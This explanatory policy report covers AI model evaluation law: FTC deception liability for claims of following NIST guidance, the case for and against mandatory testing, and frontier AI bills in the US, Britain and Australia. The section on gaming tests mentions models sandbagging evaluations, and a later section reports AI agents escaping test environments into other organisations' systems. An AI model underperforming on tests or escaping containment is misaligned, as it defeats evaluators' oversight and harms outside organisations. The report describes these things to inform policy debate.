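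The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, relies on the prospect of paying damages to make companies careful. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it does not tell them how to develop their systems. Both it and the Trump America AI Act, a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. This could matter a great deal to business customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind people who never signed them.

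*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under a general duty of care, courts would still have to decide what careful testing involves.

### When a claim to follow guidance is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was hurt. It presumes that express claims are material. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that advertises test results needs to have the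 tests.

If a developer claims to follow AI 800-2, the FTC can compare that claim with what the developer did. The guide is still voluntary, and the offence is falsely claiming to follow it. A developer that never mentions the guide therefore cannot mislead anyone about following it.

The FTC has brought this kind of case over a NIST-recommended standard before. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 to settle charges that it had falsely advertised industry-standard encryption. The FTC said the product used a weaker method than the encryption standard NIST recommends. The agency has also pursued dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from Europe.

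The FTC has applied the same rule to claims about AI performance. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53 per cent accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

It can be unclear what a company promises when it says it follows a piece of guidance. SolarWinds, a software company, said on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued it for misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a judge let part of the case continue, mainly because of the company's statements about passwords and access controls. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court finally decided what a claim to follow a NIST framework means. A claim to follow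 AI 800-2 would raise the same problem wherever its guidance is only to "consider" a practice.

Suppose Larkfield's safety report adds to the bare score: "We tested this model in accordance with NIST AI 800-2." Larkfield ran each question once and calculated no interval. A business customer would reasonably expect Larkfield to have quantified the uncertainty, one of the draft's main recommendations. The FTC would have a good case because the statement is an express claim about safety. Larkfield could answer that the draft only gives advice, but it would struggle to show that its testing had followed that advice.

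Larkfield would be safer writing "Our testing is informed by NIST guidance", which could be true if its staff had read AI 800-2 and used some of it. The FTC would have an even weaker case if Larkfield published the score without either sentence. The FTC could argue that "62 per cent" beside a threshold of 65 implies a precision that the test did not have, but a reader can see that the report gives no error bar. Hiding the score of 70 would be much worse for Larkfield, because readers would take 62 as its honest account of what it had found.

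The commuters could not sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. Many states have similar laws that let private parties sue, but the commuters' claim would fail under any that require reliance, because they never read Larkfield's report. A customer who bought the model because of the sentence would have a stronger claim.

The FTC would also struggle to fine Larkfield for a first offence. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to recover money for consumers. The FTC would more likely obtain an order forbidding Larkfield to misrepresent its testing, typically for 20 years. Each later violation could cost Larkfield up to about $53,000 at 2025 rates. If Larkfield then repeated the false claim on its website, it would be violating a binding order that named it, even if AI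 800-2 was still a draft.

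## The case for and against mandatory evaluation

The FTC can act against a developer that lies about its tests, but no federal law requires the developer to run any. Legislators in the United States, Britain and Australia are debating whether to require testing, as the European Union already does for the most capable models. They have four main options: leave evaluation voluntary, make developers disclose what evaluations they do, require an outside evaluation, or make release depend on the result. Three years of voluntary testing provide some evidence about which option would work, though less than people on either side of the debate tend to claim.

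### Who supports what

| Position | What the law would require | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | Nothing beyond what a developer has agreed to | The White House; the British government, for now |
| Disclosure | Publishing how the developer tests its models and what it finds | California's legislature, in SB 53 |
| Outside evaluation | Letting an independent evaluator examine the developer's work | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic, the Australian government |
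| Release that depends on the result | Passing an assessment or getting approval before release | Two committees of the British Parliament |

These positions overlap, since some proposals for outside evaluation would also let the government stop a model in an emergency. An emergency power is much weaker than an approval requirement because the government has to show that the model is an imminent danger, whereas approval requires the developer to show that it is safe enough. Suppose Larkfield's only evidence is its score of 62 per cent, with an interval that includes its threshold of 65. Larkfield would have to wait for better evidence if it needed approval, but it could release the model if the government had only an emergency power, because a score of 62 does not show that anyone is in imminent danger.

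### Candour, speed and access

The best argument for voluntary evaluation is that it encourages candour. A developer that shows an adviser an embarrassing test result gets free help, but one that shows it to a regulator might be fined. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a think-tank paper from the Tony Blair Institute, warns that making Britain's AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

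A legislature can avoid much of this problem by giving the powers to a different body. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI wants a similar rule. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not base penalties on what companies must report about potential unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently. Developers might remain somewhat guarded, since the regulator could learn from a report where to look.

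Voluntary guidance is also easier to revise. NIST can change AI 800-2 at any time, while a change to a test method in a statute has to wait for the legislature to amend it. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a weaker argument against requiring evaluation at all. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that a bill on frontier AI delegate technical details such as thresholds and metrics. Delegation would still involve delays, because an American agency would have to go through rulemaking.

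Developers might also respond to mandatory evaluation by keeping their models out of a country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Most large American developers still sell in the EU, and many signed its code of practice. Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power, so it would probably do better to adopt requirements that developers already meet elsewhere than to invent its own.

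### The case for disclosure alone

California's disclosure approach suits a field where nobody yet knows which tests to require. *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence while developers still choose their own methods. If ten developers each publish a different way of testing for chemical weapons skills, officials can compare them before making one compulsory.

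Disclosure cannot reveal the results of tests nobody ran, and the results that are published are hard to compare. Members of Parliament heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. *Trust but Verify* accepts part of this criticism and treats SB 53 as only a first step.

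The White House has opposed even a disclosure law. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it then died in the Senate.

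### Commercial pressure and outside evaluators

Competition is the main reason to require an outside evaluation. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor finish similar models in the same week. Each could spend a month on outside tests, which would earn it $10 million in extra trust from customers. But if only one of them waits, the other takes $40 million of its sales. The payoffs in millions of dollars, with Larkfield's first, are:

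| | Competitor tests | Competitor releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | 10, 10 | −30, 40 |
| Larkfield releases at once | 40, −30 | 0, 0 |

Larkfield earns more by releasing at once, whatever the competitor does, and the same is true of the competitor. Both therefore skip the tests and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had tested. A law requiring both to test would leave both better off.

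Real developers do not always behave like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But former employees of AI companies told the Commons committee about commercial pressures and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. A single delay is also weak evidence of what a company would do if it were about to lose its lead.

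A law can remove this pressure only among the companies it covers. If Larkfield's competitor releases an open model from a country with no such law, Larkfield still loses customers while it waits. The Commons committee is especially concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control after release. Voluntary evaluation has the same gap, and it also leaves out domestic companies that decline to take part.

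Legislators would also have to decide who evaluates the models. A public institute takes no fees from developers, but it may have too few staff to test every model, and the officials who oversee it may interfere. Licensed private evaluators could expand faster to meet demand, but they have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them, as under Illinois's audit law. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning evaluators to developers and charging the developers a fee.

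### Gaming the tests

If the law fixes a test, developers may prepare their models for it without making them safer. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and the company admitted it in 2015. An AI developer could similarly train a model on likely test questions, or the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform).

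Developers are also tempted to game voluntary tests. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on a popular chatbot ranking with an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower. Gaming is therefore a reason to keep some questions secret and change them often, whether or not the test is compulsory. The EU took a similar approach to car emissions by requiring tests on real roads, which are harder to anticipate than a fixed laboratory procedure.

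### Errors in a release threshold

Immature testing methods are a more serious objection, especially to making release depend on a score. Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards whenever a model scores 65 per cent or more on Larkfield's 200 questions. If a model would answer 68 per cent of all such questions correctly, its score on the test has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/200), or about 3.3 percentage points. About one time in six, it would score below 65 per cent and the rule would not apply.

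The legislature could lower the trigger to 58 to allow for uncertainty. The rule would then almost always cover the 68 per cent model, but a model with a true score of 55 would also trigger it about one time in five. Keeping the trigger at 65 and using 2,000 questions would cut the chance of missing the 68 per cent model to about one in 500. More questions would not help if they were poor evidence of whether the model could assist a real attacker.

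These errors would remain if the decision were left to Larkfield. The company would rely on the same 200 questions, and it has a financial reason to prefer missing a danger over delaying a harmless product. The uncertainty is a reason not to adopt an automatic rule based on one benchmark. A regulator could instead consider several kinds of evidence and give reasons for its decision, though developers would find the outcome harder to predict.

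### How developers kept earlier promises

Companies have been making voluntary commitments on testing since July 2023, when the Biden White House announced the first set. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists company promises to conduct internal and external red teaming for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the most advanced models at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model only as capable as GPT-4 without this testing and not break its commitments.

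Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had published nothing about it, so the study is stronger evidence about disclosure than about conduct. But if researchers cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise, customers and officials are unlikely to know either.

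The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, including the risks they would consider intolerable, by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. By March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks, while 20 companies had signed the commitments. Publication is the easiest part to verify, but it does not show that a company followed its framework when doing so could delay or prevent a release.

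### Late access and completed evaluations

Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing before release, but Britain soon had trouble getting access to models. In 2024, a parliamentary committee expressed concern about Politico reports that the British institute had been unable to test some of the new models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models (Wired-Gov).

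Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer example of late access. Google released the model in March 2025 and later told TIME that it had shared it with the British institute only after release. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

A legal right to test models before their release in Britain would have helped with Gemini, which the public could use there. It would probably not have covered Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations.

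The institutes have still done a lot of testing without legal powers. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026, or roughly one a month since it began, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. These totals cannot be added together, because the institutes have sometimes tested the same models. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how many models the institutes asked for, how many they received before release, and how often developers made changes because of the results.

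This record shows that companies can cooperate even when the law doesn't compel them. But access was least reliable when a developer was in a hurry or another government objected, and a public evaluation could matter a great deal in those cases.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing escaped from their test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems. Supporters of regulation cite these incidents as proof that voluntary oversight has failed. The incidents do show that developers misjudged how well they could contain their models, and that outsiders bore some of the consequences.

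The breaches are weaker evidence for compulsory testing before release. At least one began during a developer's own evaluation of an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Requiring more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more breaches if developers ran them in badly secured environments. The Commons committee wants safeguards to cover training and internal use, which addresses the risk of breaches before release more directly.

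Some legislators have missed this point. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed one of the breaches, but the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not have applied to that breach.

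The incidents also do not allow a fair comparison of voluntary and mandatory oversight. The European Commission could not enforce its evaluation rules until August, so nobody can say whether an active regulator would have prevented the incidents. Developers did disclose several of them, which shows some openness, but outsiders cannot count any they did not disclose. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That is reassuring about the harm so far, but it may be a poor guide to what a more capable agent could do.

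### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded to growing concern about AI with another voluntary commitment, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The press uses two names for the document. Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

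Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports and oversees the process.

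The third layer goes beyond a general promise of red teaming because an outsider has to assess whether the controls work. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. They will meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and could adopt AI 800-2 or write something less demanding. If Larkfield joined, its auditor might confirm that the company had applied its 65 per cent threshold correctly, but not ask for a confidence interval.

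In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The text gives his view some support, because companies can start on the four layers immediately instead of waiting for Congress. Critics can reply that companies also made commitments at the White House in 2023 and, as far as outsiders could tell, kept them unevenly.

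The accord creates no legal duty, but a large developer that copied the four layers into its framework under SB 53 would have to follow them. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the signatories accept that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The leading House bill on outside evaluation is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits, risk frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

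The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that such an order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. The Secretary could therefore act on a dangerous agent still in testing. A disputed benchmark score would rarely prove an imminent catastrophe, so this power would pose little risk to Larkfield even if an auditor measured 70 per cent.

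The main dispute is over state law. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. In June, 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose a three-year freeze on state AI laws in an earlier draft. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

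Trahan has since revised her part of the deal. Her outline of 19 November would make federal law a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. She had not published the revised bill by late November.

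Uniform national rules would be simpler for developers, and a single audit would cost less than several. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would be somewhat less simple but would protect against a weak federal standard. The choice matters more when test methods are immature, because states can try different requirements and Congress can learn from the results. However, developers would have to pay for those experiments and might have to run slightly different tests for each state.

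### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have several competing plans:

- Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a process led by NIST to test and verify models.
- Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
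- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

Warner's plan would strengthen evaluation guidance the most. It would give NIST a statutory role in testing commercial models, but NIST's methods would bind developers only if the final bill required them to take part in the testing.

Anthropic has its own draft bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review large developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. According to Baker Botts'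 summary, chemical weapons are not covered, so Larkfield's chemical weapons score could not justify an order even at 100 per cent.

The draft shows that at least one leading developer accepts mandatory evaluation, but it also reflects that company's interests. A firm that already employs many testers can comply more easily than a new competitor, and the draft would override some state laws and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. Judges could protect developers from arbitrary orders, but unless they acted quickly, a developer might release the model before the hearing.

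Any of these bills would probably need President Trump's signature, because Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws broadly. The law firm also expects members to question the US centre about its evaluations, staffing and independence. They can do that without passing a law, and hearings may reveal how the voluntary agreements have worked.

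### Britain and Australia

Two parliamentary committees in Britain want to replace voluntary evaluation with law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, and discusses prior approval for high-risk activities. In announcing the report, the committee pointed out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases they consider unacceptable.

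On 18 November, the Commons business committee made a more detailed proposal, calling on the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A regulator separate from the AI Security Institute could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept. This would keep the institute's advisers out of enforcement, although developers would know that the institute's advice could reach the regulator.

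Ministers have become less definite about legislation. Earlier in this Parliament, the government promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, defended regulating most AI systems at the point of use. In September, by then minister for AI, he told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

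Regulating AI where people use it has some advantages, because existing regulators know their industries and the same model may be harmless in a shop but dangerous in a hospital. Britain's data protection regulator told the human rights committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulating use works less well for an ability such as helping someone make a weapon, because the developer is better placed than any user to find it before release.

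Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He called for an international agreement that would include independent checks on how developers manage risk. For now, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

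Australia has moved closer to mandatory evaluation. On 10 November its government announced that companies operating frontier AI in the country would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, under a new regulator. Parliament has not yet passed the plan. The committee that advised the government wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers' systems. It also suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Australia adopts that suggestion, an evaluation by the British or American institute could help a developer satisfy Australian law, even though neither institute had the power to require it.
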